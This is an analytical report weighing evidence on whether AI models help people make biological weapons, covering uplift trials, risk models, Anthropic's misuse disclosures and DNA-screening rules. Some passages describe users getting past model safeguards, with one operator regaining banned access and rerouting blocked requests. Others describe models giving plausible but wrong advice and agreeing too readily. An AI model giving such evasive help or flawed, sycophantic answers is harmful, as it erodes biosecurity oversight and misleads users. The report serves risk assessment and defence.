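Many working scientists are unconvinced for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of uplift studies. Quite a few think current measures are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, the Japanese edition of a September 2026 article by Jessica Hamzelou. War on the Rocks describes some biologists as too dismissive, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both know AI and have worked on synthetic virus design. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, says the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk is relatively limited, the Greek news site enikos.gr reported in September 2026 from a *New York Times* analysis. He adds that models built specifically for biology may change this. Endy was speaking about current systems, so pointing out that the models of 2024 are obsolete doesn't answer him.

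Batalis and David Manheim play down AI for a different reason. Manheim told Transformer that almost none of the measures needed against biological risk involve AI. Batalis thinks that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would help most. As of February 2026, no US law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the Trump administration had laid off nearly a quarter of the health department's staff. CSET adds that US policies on research that makes pathogens more dangerous do not clearly define which work they cover.

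The two positions conflict, although people often group these scientists together as sceptics. If the basic gaps are as serious as Batalis says, existing controls are not enough.

US screening frameworks have improved practice in federally funded research but do not bind every private DNA provider, according to the Belfer Center. This contradicts the claim that existing controls are enough, at least for one important control in one country. The US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire. How far the rules close the gap will depend on whom they cover and how well officials enforce them.

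The reply to Batalis and Manheim is that a country can do both. Götting, for example, wants many imperfect layers of defence and accepts that most of them may have nothing to do with AI. He hardly disagrees with them, since they were ranking priorities and his point is that lower priorities can still be worthwhile. Manheim himself would remove material on the microbiology of infectious diseases from language models' training data, and he finds the uncertainty about AI-designed pathogens "very, very worrying".

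Their ranking would hold even if models became much more capable. Screening DNA orders and rebuilding public health agencies would help against attackers with or without an AI model, and stronger public health agencies would also help in a natural outbreak. But the ranking does not show that AI adds little danger. If a model made laboratory work easier, unscreened DNA orders would become more dangerous, and the same facts would support both Batalis's priorities and Amodei's alarm.

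## Does AI help people succeed in a laboratory?

OpenAI's o3 model had outscored most expert virologists on a written test. In summer 2025, 77 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, where they could use o3 and rival models. They completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. This is the best-measured part of the dispute, and people now argue less about either result than about why a model that did so well on the test did not help novices complete the tasks more often.

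### Written tests

Two of the most common tests of biological risk are multiple-choice quizzes about protocols and hazardous facts. Leading models were getting near-perfect scores on them in 2023, according to Transformer. In 2025, SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which it designed to be harder and closer to laboratory work. The test has 322 questions, some with images, and focuses on working out why an experiment has failed. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material.

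The test is difficult partly because of its format. As Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing blindly at four statements would be right one time in 16. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask a colleague or a language model. Their average of 22 per cent, reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, is respectable under such strict marking.

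GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored every expert. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models. SecureBio publishes one score for the full test and another for the questions without images, so figures from different sources may not be comparable. The best models are well ahead of the experts on any of these figures.

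Even so, a model that scores 52 per cent gets nearly half the questions wrong. A virologist can often recognise a bad answer and ask again, but a beginner may act on it.

This is one reason why a high test score need not lead to success in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give others in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The tests consist of short, on-screen problems that experts write in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it without knowing the right words, judge the model's advice and then carry it out by hand. The work also takes weeks, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

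METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, cites o3's score as background to Hong and colleagues' trial. Nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it. One of METR's researchers was a senior author on the trial.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so "novice" here means someone new to laboratory work who may still know some biology.

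All participants took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them. Active Site obtained access to the models without safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions, so the classifiers cannot explain the result.

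Participants then worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled viral reverse genetics (producing a virus from its known genetic sequence) but involved no dangerous pathogen. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. They could watch videos and read forums, but could not message anyone or study the subject between sessions. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. Active Site registered its main measure in advance, so it could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

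That measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four. The trial therefore found no evidence that models helped people complete the tasks.

The results for individual tasks look a little better for the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, in two versions of the sample, so one significant result alone is weak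 evidence. But the model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

People with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the group without models completed the step. They estimate an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress. This could matter very little in practice, since an incomplete virus does no harm, but it could also be important because someone who reaches a late step may succeed with more time.

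To get a single estimate from so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial ended. They estimate that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit, and the probability of any benefit is about 85 per cent. This is probably the most useful number from the trial, but it is less trustworthy than a measure fixed in advance, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more freedom to find a pattern.

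### How much the trial can rule out

The organisers expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but far fewer people finished. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that outside forecasters were also too optimistic, with median predictions of 12 and 27 per cent.

With so few successes, a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance if models had tripled them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that, with only about 6 per cent of each group succeeding, one or two lucky people can change the result. If two more members of the model group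 had finished, the headline result would have been a small advantage for AI.

The trial is strong evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 model could turn an ordinary student into a competent virologist over a summer, though it does not prove that models are useless. The pooled estimate makes more than a 2.6-fold improvement on a typical task unlikely, and some people had expected far more.

The trial provides less evidence about the rare individuals on whom Amodei's argument depends. If a model greatly improved the prospects of one novice in 1,000, a group of 77 would probably not include such a person. The internet group also deserves more attention than it usually gets, because about one in 15 of its members completed the core tasks without a teacher or an AI model.

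However, those five people had not done the equivalent of making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people complete the tasks separately rather than as one project. This made the trial easier than real life, but it was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks, worked half days and could not ask an experienced person for help. A determined group might have a year and help from someone with a biology degree. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the best available AI.

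The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Developers have an interest in a reassuring result, but the independent random assignment, blind assessment and advance registration make it hard to see how that interest could have affected the main finding.

### Wrong advice from the models

People in the model group sent the models about 23 prompts a day on average, but rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

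SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to see how much those wrong answers mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., November 2026) reports the results. It focuses on one of the core tasks, in which participants had to make two choices that needed only a computer before they began work at the bench. A model should be most useful for these choices because they require no manual skill.

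According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group asked for the right materials and only 12 of them went on to complete the task. On those figures about four in five failed at the bench, which looks like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several items, some right and some wrong. The notebooks recorded what each person actually used in their last attempt:

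| Stage of the task (model group) | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choice of materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not separately counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded in the laboratory, because everyone else had already made a mistake that would spoil the work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent. The original figures imply a success rate of 21 per cent.

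Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%". They are right to be cautious, because the 29 people who got the computer work right may also have been the most careful at the bench, in which case the others would have done worse there even with perfect advice. More than half of the 29 still failed the hands-on step, so practical skill probably did hold some people back.

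The recount helps to explain why the model group gained so little. The models often gave misleading advice where they should have given their users the biggest advantage. Hong and colleagues had seen signs of this. People with models put in their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The explanation is incomplete because the counts above cover only the model group. Measuring how much the bad advice hurt the group's results would also require knowing how often people without models made the same mistakes.

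This finding fits the sceptics' warning about beginners and bad advice, but it weakens their argument that the trial shows tacit knowledge is the barrier, since many people failed before tacit knowledge mattered. Better models may also remove this cause of failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask, much better.

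By a rough calculation, if a flawless model had steered all 60 people to the right choices and 41 per cent had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have completed this task, twice the actual number. That assumption is generous, and each of them would still have had to complete the other core tasks. The comparison between the 2025 and 2026 models also concerns the quality of advice, and better advice raises success only if people can understand it and carry it out.

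### The same models on paper

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They worked mainly at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for them, and at SecureBio. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight tests. Some of the novices had a choice of models, while the others had only the internet. All the novices worked entirely on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

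Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the tests had scores from experts using only the internet, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models, including some from subjects such as English and philosophy, scored 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times, compared with 22 per cent for the experts.

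Novices can improve by a large ratio and still score low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique that its author wrote with AI assistance, gives their accuracy as 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them. If those figures are right, novices with models still got about five answers in six wrong. The second rate is also 3.4 times the first, so the published ratio cannot have come from simply dividing one by the other.

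The design has other weaknesses. Only ten people did most of the written tests, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task each. Some participants already had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts. A few found test questions online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop one test early. The comparison with experts is also loose, because experts had at most half an hour per question and novices had ample time. These weaknesses seem unlikely to account for a fourfold difference, but they make the exact multiple less certain.

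The models in the laboratory trial were similar to, and the same age as, those that helped so much on written tasks, so age alone doesn't readily explain the weak laboratory result. Correct answers may not have led to successful experiments, or the laboratory tasks may have required kinds of answers that the models were worse at giving.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people using models often did worse than the same kinds of model answering alone. The participants sometimes failed to ask for the right help or to accept good answers. Hong and colleagues suspect something similar in the laboratory. Forty per cent of their participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, even though many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Persuading novices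 to use AI more may therefore achieve little, whereas a model that prompts them for the right information might help more.

Nearly 90 per cent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. This finding is based on participants' own accounts, and it doesn't show that the information would have been sufficient to cause harm.

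### Developers' trials with experts

Developers have also tested people with advanced training, whom many biosecurity specialists worry about more than beginners. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and that of students by 0.25. The study found no statistically significant uplift, so these gains may be due to chance.

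Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. For example, protocol scores nearly doubled with Opus 4.5. The April 2026 trial of Mythos Preview involved 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with a model averaged 64 per cent of the available marks, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. However, none of the plans was fully workable.

Anthropic had earlier given novices similar planning exercises, and the results contributed to its decision to put stronger safeguards on Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

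Interviews and open-ended testing suggest the same difference between beginners and experts. Google and Anthropic have asked specialists to try to get dangerous help from their models. Transformer reports that models generally made experts faster but confused novices by agreeing too readily, leaving out detail and showing poor judgement about strategy. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and found that it often withheld practical detail and offered high-level guidance instead. They thought the lack of detail probably limited the model's value to novices, but that the guidance could still help an experienced person choose a research direction. In one case the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study not yet published.

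These findings deserve some weight, but developers chose the tasks, ran most of the tests and decided what to publish. The trials also stop at a written plan. Trained biologists would probably keep more of the benefit in the laboratory than novices do, because they already have the manual skills that beginners lack and are better able to spot bad advice. This is a plausible inference from the novice trials, but the experts' written scores can't confirm it. People who worry about a disgruntled virologist therefore have little reason to be reassured by a disappointing result for novices.

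### Two readings of the gap

| Study | Participants | Setting | Date of models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers | 2023 | Small gains, not significant |
| Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio | About three dozen experts, for comparison | Written test | April 2026 (GPT-5.5) | Experts 22%, model alone 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer tasks | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
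| Anthropic | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plans | April 2026 | 64% of marks with a model, 37% without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | Mid-2025 | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core tasks; about 1.4 times per task (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | The 77 novices with models in the same trial | Conversations and notebooks | Mid-2025 | On one task, 29 people, not 56, had made the right choices before bench work |

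People who doubt the danger think AI helps less with laboratory work than with written tests. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge*, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does, that finding instructions was never the hard part. Biologists, like plumbers and surgeons, learn by failing repeatedly beside someone who knows the work. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately. On this view, the written tests measure what models are good at, without testing the hands-on skills that people lack. The trial gives this view some support, because participants preferred videos that showed them what to do. So few of them could meet the pass mark for a preliminary exercise that the organisers also had to relax it on the second day.

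Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, think this view treats very different skills as one obstacle. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026) ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor or weeks without one, that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that school pupils can learn basic techniques quickly. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience would do little to stop a beginner.

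Jia and colleagues' figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, though mostly with teachers, equipment and a course designed by someone else. They also rely on the claim that basic skills would be enough, which is much harder to test than how long it takes to learn to use a pipette. If making a dangerous agent regularly produces undocumented failures, the years of experience at the far end of their scale would matter again.

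The trial's results don't fit a simple version of either view. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected beginners to find difficult because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Models also seemed to help most with this task. On the task that began with computer work, they often gave bad advice and produced no clear benefit. If hands-on skill were the only thing AI could not supply, models should have helped more with the computer work than with cell culture. But nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, in a laboratory already built and stocked for them, so even learnable skills were difficult to combine in that time.

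## What stops an attack besides missing knowledge

A model that made ordinary students competent in the laboratory might still add little risk if hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, or if most people who tried would fail for other reasons.

### The risk as a product

To compare these obstacles, it helps to write the expected number of deaths in a year as a product:

Expected deaths = W × T × S × D

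W is the number of people who want to cause mass death with a disease, T is the share of them who try in a given year, S is the share of attempts that succeed, and D is the number of deaths from a successful attempt. Anterola and colleagues used the same formula but combined W and T into a single factor, the number of attempts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack, 1 in 100 of them tries each year, 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds, and each success kills a million people. There would be ten attempts a year and an average of one success every 1,000 years. If an AI model doubled the success rate, there would be one every 500 years. AI would have doubled the risk of a catastrophe, but one would still be very unlikely in any given year. The expected loss would rise from 1,000 deaths a year to 2,000. If 1 attempt in 10 already succeeded, the same doubling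 would mean an average of two catastrophes a year instead of one.

AI could most directly change the success rate, by helping with laboratory work and planning. It could raise the number of deaths if it helped someone find a more dangerous agent, or lower it if it sped up vaccines. It might also increase the share who try, since people are more likely to start something they expect to finish. Better scientific advice seems less likely to make more people want an epidemic. Because the factors multiply, doubling three of them would raise the expected loss eightfold.

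### What past attacks can show

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent, money and staff for an attack. Righetti (2025) estimates that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The cult recruited science graduates and tried several times to produce biological agents, but failed and turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. According to Transformer, hundreds or even thousands could have died if the cult had carried out its original plan, but Manheim says its members never worked out how and where to release the sarin.

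Sceptics can cite Aum as proof that money and trained people are not enough, but the cult failed partly because it lacked skills, some of which a good model might supply. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought Aum might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been available.

The anthrax letters killed only five people, although the main suspect already had rare expertise.

The strongest evidence that skill alone doesn't lead to attacks is that almost none of the people who earned biology doctorates in the US have used their training to kill. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, which at that rate would be about 250,000 since 2001. Many of these people could not make a virus, so the number who could have attacked but didn't is smaller than that total. They also differ from the general population in ways that may make them less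 violent, so their restraint is only weak evidence of what other people would do with the same skills.

So few attacks have taken place that the record supports only rough conclusions. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. If the chance of one had been 12 per cent a year, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing none in the past 25 years, so a rate that high is unlikely. The chance of seeing none would have been about 78 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and 96 per cent at 0.15 per cent. The record can hardly distinguish between these two rates, even though one is almost seven times the other.

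The record also leaves out plots that people abandoned or the police never made public. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant toxin, in the US this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, official records understate that number by a factor of 30 or more, though many of those people did little to act on their intention.

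### Righetti's estimate

Righetti's report is the most detailed public attempt to estimate the whole product. It covers only what he calls "lone wolf" epidemics, in which one to five people, not directed by any state or terrorist organisation, make and release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. His model has six factors, which he estimated from past cases, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

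He then asked what would happen if AI passed two thresholds and nobody added new safeguards. The first is that, in a controlled trial, AI enables 10 more in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is that AI helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory.

| Factor | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science and engineering bachelor's degrees | Other people |
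|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% with AI | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Of those, could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

The summary table in Righetti's report labels the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the body of the report treats these figures as success rates. The last two factors are the same for everyone, with or without AI: a 20 per cent chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it does.

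Righetti ran simulations across the full range of each factor, so his results do not exactly match the product of these central values. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90 per cent ranges:

| Estimate | Without the new AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13) |
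| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01 to 1) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

On Righetti's central estimate, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, to 1 per cent. He values the extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. He puts the expected toll at 50,000 deaths a year if AI also helped attackers find viruses more likely to cause an epidemic. He leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents, so he suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from this kind of AI.

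The ranges matter more than the central estimates. Righetti's range for the present runs from 1 epidemic in 5,000 years to 1 in about 70, which overlaps with his range for the AI scenario. Two people could accept his method and still disagree more about today's risk than about what AI would add to it. The reviewers gave similar medians, but that is only mildly reassuring because they were responding to his analysis rather than making their own estimates from scratch.

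The weakest estimates are of how many people would attempt an attack. For people with a bachelor's degree, Righetti started partly from a judgement that about two people in 30 years might have chosen a contagious agent if they could have made one. He also used the rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate their president, about 0.1 attempts per million people a year. Survey answers ran as high as 100 per million, though he suspects that some respondents misread the question.

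In Righetti's model, about 89,000 people could already make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. Obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, stop one to two thirds of those who could succeed inside it. The scarcity of people who would try reduces the risk by a factor of millions. If he is roughly right, the main thing preventing attacks today is that hardly anyone able to carry one out wants to.

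Skill still matters. Multiplying Righetti's central values suggests that people with biology doctorates account for about 70 per cent of expected attacks now, but under 20 per cent in his AI scenario, because there are so many more people with less training. So specialists who worry mainly about a disgruntled virologist may be right about the present, while Amodei may be right about a future in which models are much better at teaching.

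The laboratory trial provides no evidence that models had reached the first threshold by mid-2025. Its result is hard to reconcile with a ten-percentage-point gain on a harder task, but it is not direct evidence about newer models.

### Whether AI would change who tries

Righetti's scenario makes people more capable and also doubles the rate at which those without a biology doctorate attempt an attack. By the same rough multiplication, the doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase in risk. He argues that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20 per cent chance. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for the size of the effect.

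For the same reason, he assumes that people with a biology doctorate are ten times as likely to try as those with a bachelor's degree. Amodei suspects the opposite, that skill and the wish to kill rarely go together. Both views can be right if skilled people are less likely to want an epidemic but much more likely to act when they do. In that case AI could remove a reason for not trying, and the low number of past attempts would be a poor guide to the number of future ones.

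There are some historical reasons to expect little change. Terrorists usually prefer simple methods, and many want publicity or political gains rather than as many deaths as possible. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that do not spread from person to person, and COVID-19 does not seem to have increased either group's interest in biological weapons.

A lone attacker, however, may have fewer supporters to protect from a contagious disease. Violent people also often copy one another, as Amodei notes. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out half of them. A widely reported attempt with a virus might likewise inspire imitators, whether or not AI was involved.

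Patience is another limit. Righetti estimates that, of people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. He based his estimates on past terrorist plots and the survey, then compared them with how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. In the survey, the median respondent gave someone with a bachelor's degree a 0.8 per cent chance of making a virus after three months of effort and a 7 per cent chance after a year. On those figures, most of the successes would come from the few people who lasted at least a year. A model that helped only the most determined would add little risk. To add more, it would need to help people succeed within three to six months or persuade more of them to keep going.

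### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Righetti's model depends on estimates of what people might do. In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence about five real cases in which, it said, scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic believed no private company had published such evidence before.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that might make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator regained access within days and later began sending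 sensitive requests to more permissive models.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, and the company judged that these two models had mainly given clerical help with analysis and planning. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

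None of the cases shows that anyone was making a weapon or meant to. Anthropic did not measure how much faster or better the scientists worked with Claude than without it. The users were all scientists with institutional backing, unlike the untrained loner in Amodei's argument. The cases are relevant to whether AI could help state programmes, a possibility Righetti left out, but they provide almost no evidence about how many private individuals would attempt an attack.

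Anthropic treats the users' efforts to hide as a warning sign. But a scientist in a blocked country has to conceal their location to use Claude even for harmless work, which weakens this evidence. The need to conceal a location does less to explain why a researcher working on toxins for a national programme asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports.

People who read the findings before publication drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea have active weapons programmes, a belief that makes secretive research with military links look much more sinister.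 Susan Monarez, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw real-world evidence of bad actors seeking AI's help. But Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya work "was meant to be weaponised".

The sceptical response was that nobody outside Anthropic can check the claims. The National (2026) quotes an unnamed X user making this complaint, which is poor evidence of what informed sceptics think. But the complaint is fair, because Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and many scientific details, partly to protect scientists it was not accusing of anything. Even if every fact in the account is true, a sceptic can point out that the help in the bird flu case was mostly clerical.

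The cases show that skilled researchers at some state-linked institutions wanted these models enough to get around restrictions. Anthropic could see this partly because its models run on a closed system, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably identify a user's intent in this kind of work, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. Weber also wants to limit access to trusted researchers.

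### Rules on synthetic DNA

On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*.

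Until then, screening had been "largely an honor system", as Gammack, a DNA company executive, put it in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack says screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win business from one that screens. Drew Endy, who thinks today's chatbots add relatively little risk, called the change from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague.

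The policy's main weakness is that it binds only scientists with federal grants, and a lone attacker is unlikely to be one of them. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will end up screening all their customers, including those without grants. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover machines already in use or other ways of making dangerous pathogens. Endy worries that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for much of the work, may not get the money to do it in time.

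NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close part of the gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the commerce secretary to require every gene-synthesis provider to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US requirements to keep access to the US market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

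Screening also has to keep up with AI-designed sequences. Most systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, so they are less reliable at catching a dangerous design that looks unfamiliar. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a federal standard would change on 13 October from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. Eleven days before the change, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

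In Righetti's model, better screening would lower the share of capable people who succeed outside the laboratory. Halving that share for everyone would halve the risk. To cancel the sevenfold increase in his AI scenario, screening and other obstacles would have to cut the share to about a seventh of its present level. One rule with partial coverage seems unlikely to achieve that, though Righetti notes that mandatory screening would change his estimates.

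### Several layers at once

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy based on the view that no single measure is enough. Guerra, its lead author, describes nine measures meant to detect, disrupt or deter an attacker at different stages. The strategy is aimed at catastrophes at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. It addresses how AI could contribute to one by making weapons easier to acquire, helping people get around biosecurity controls, or enabling designs not found in nature.

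Several partial safeguards can together stop most attacks, for the same reason that an attack requiring many steps is less likely to succeed. Three measures that each stop half of all attempts would together let through one in eight, provided that attempts that get past one measure are no more likely than the rest to get past the others. That may not be true, because someone able to make a virus is probably also unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely to overcome the remaining obstacles. Reviewers of an early draft of Righetti's report made this point, and he raised his estimates of success outside the laboratory in response. Layered safeguards may therefore work less well against the few experts than against the many people with little skill.

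Some protection does not depend on stopping the attacker. Gronvall regards DNA screening as necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which lower the number of deaths if an attack succeeds.

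## How much of the work AI can do without an expert

In the trials with novices, participants had to ask a model the right questions, judge its answers and carry out its advice. An AI system that did the expert's part of the work itself would require much less from its user. If such systems arrive soon, the failure of novices using a chatbot in 2025 will be a poor guide to what novices can do with AI later.

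### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers one question at a time, whereas an agent can plan, remember earlier results and carry out a long series of steps with other programs, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains. If a biologist wanted an enzyme that survives higher temperatures, a chatbot might recommend a design tool and describe how to use it. An agent could choose the tool, prepare the input, run the tool, find that most of the results look unstable, change the settings and try again. The software around a model can make it considerably more capable, according to Chan and colleagues, so a question-only test may understate what the model can do.

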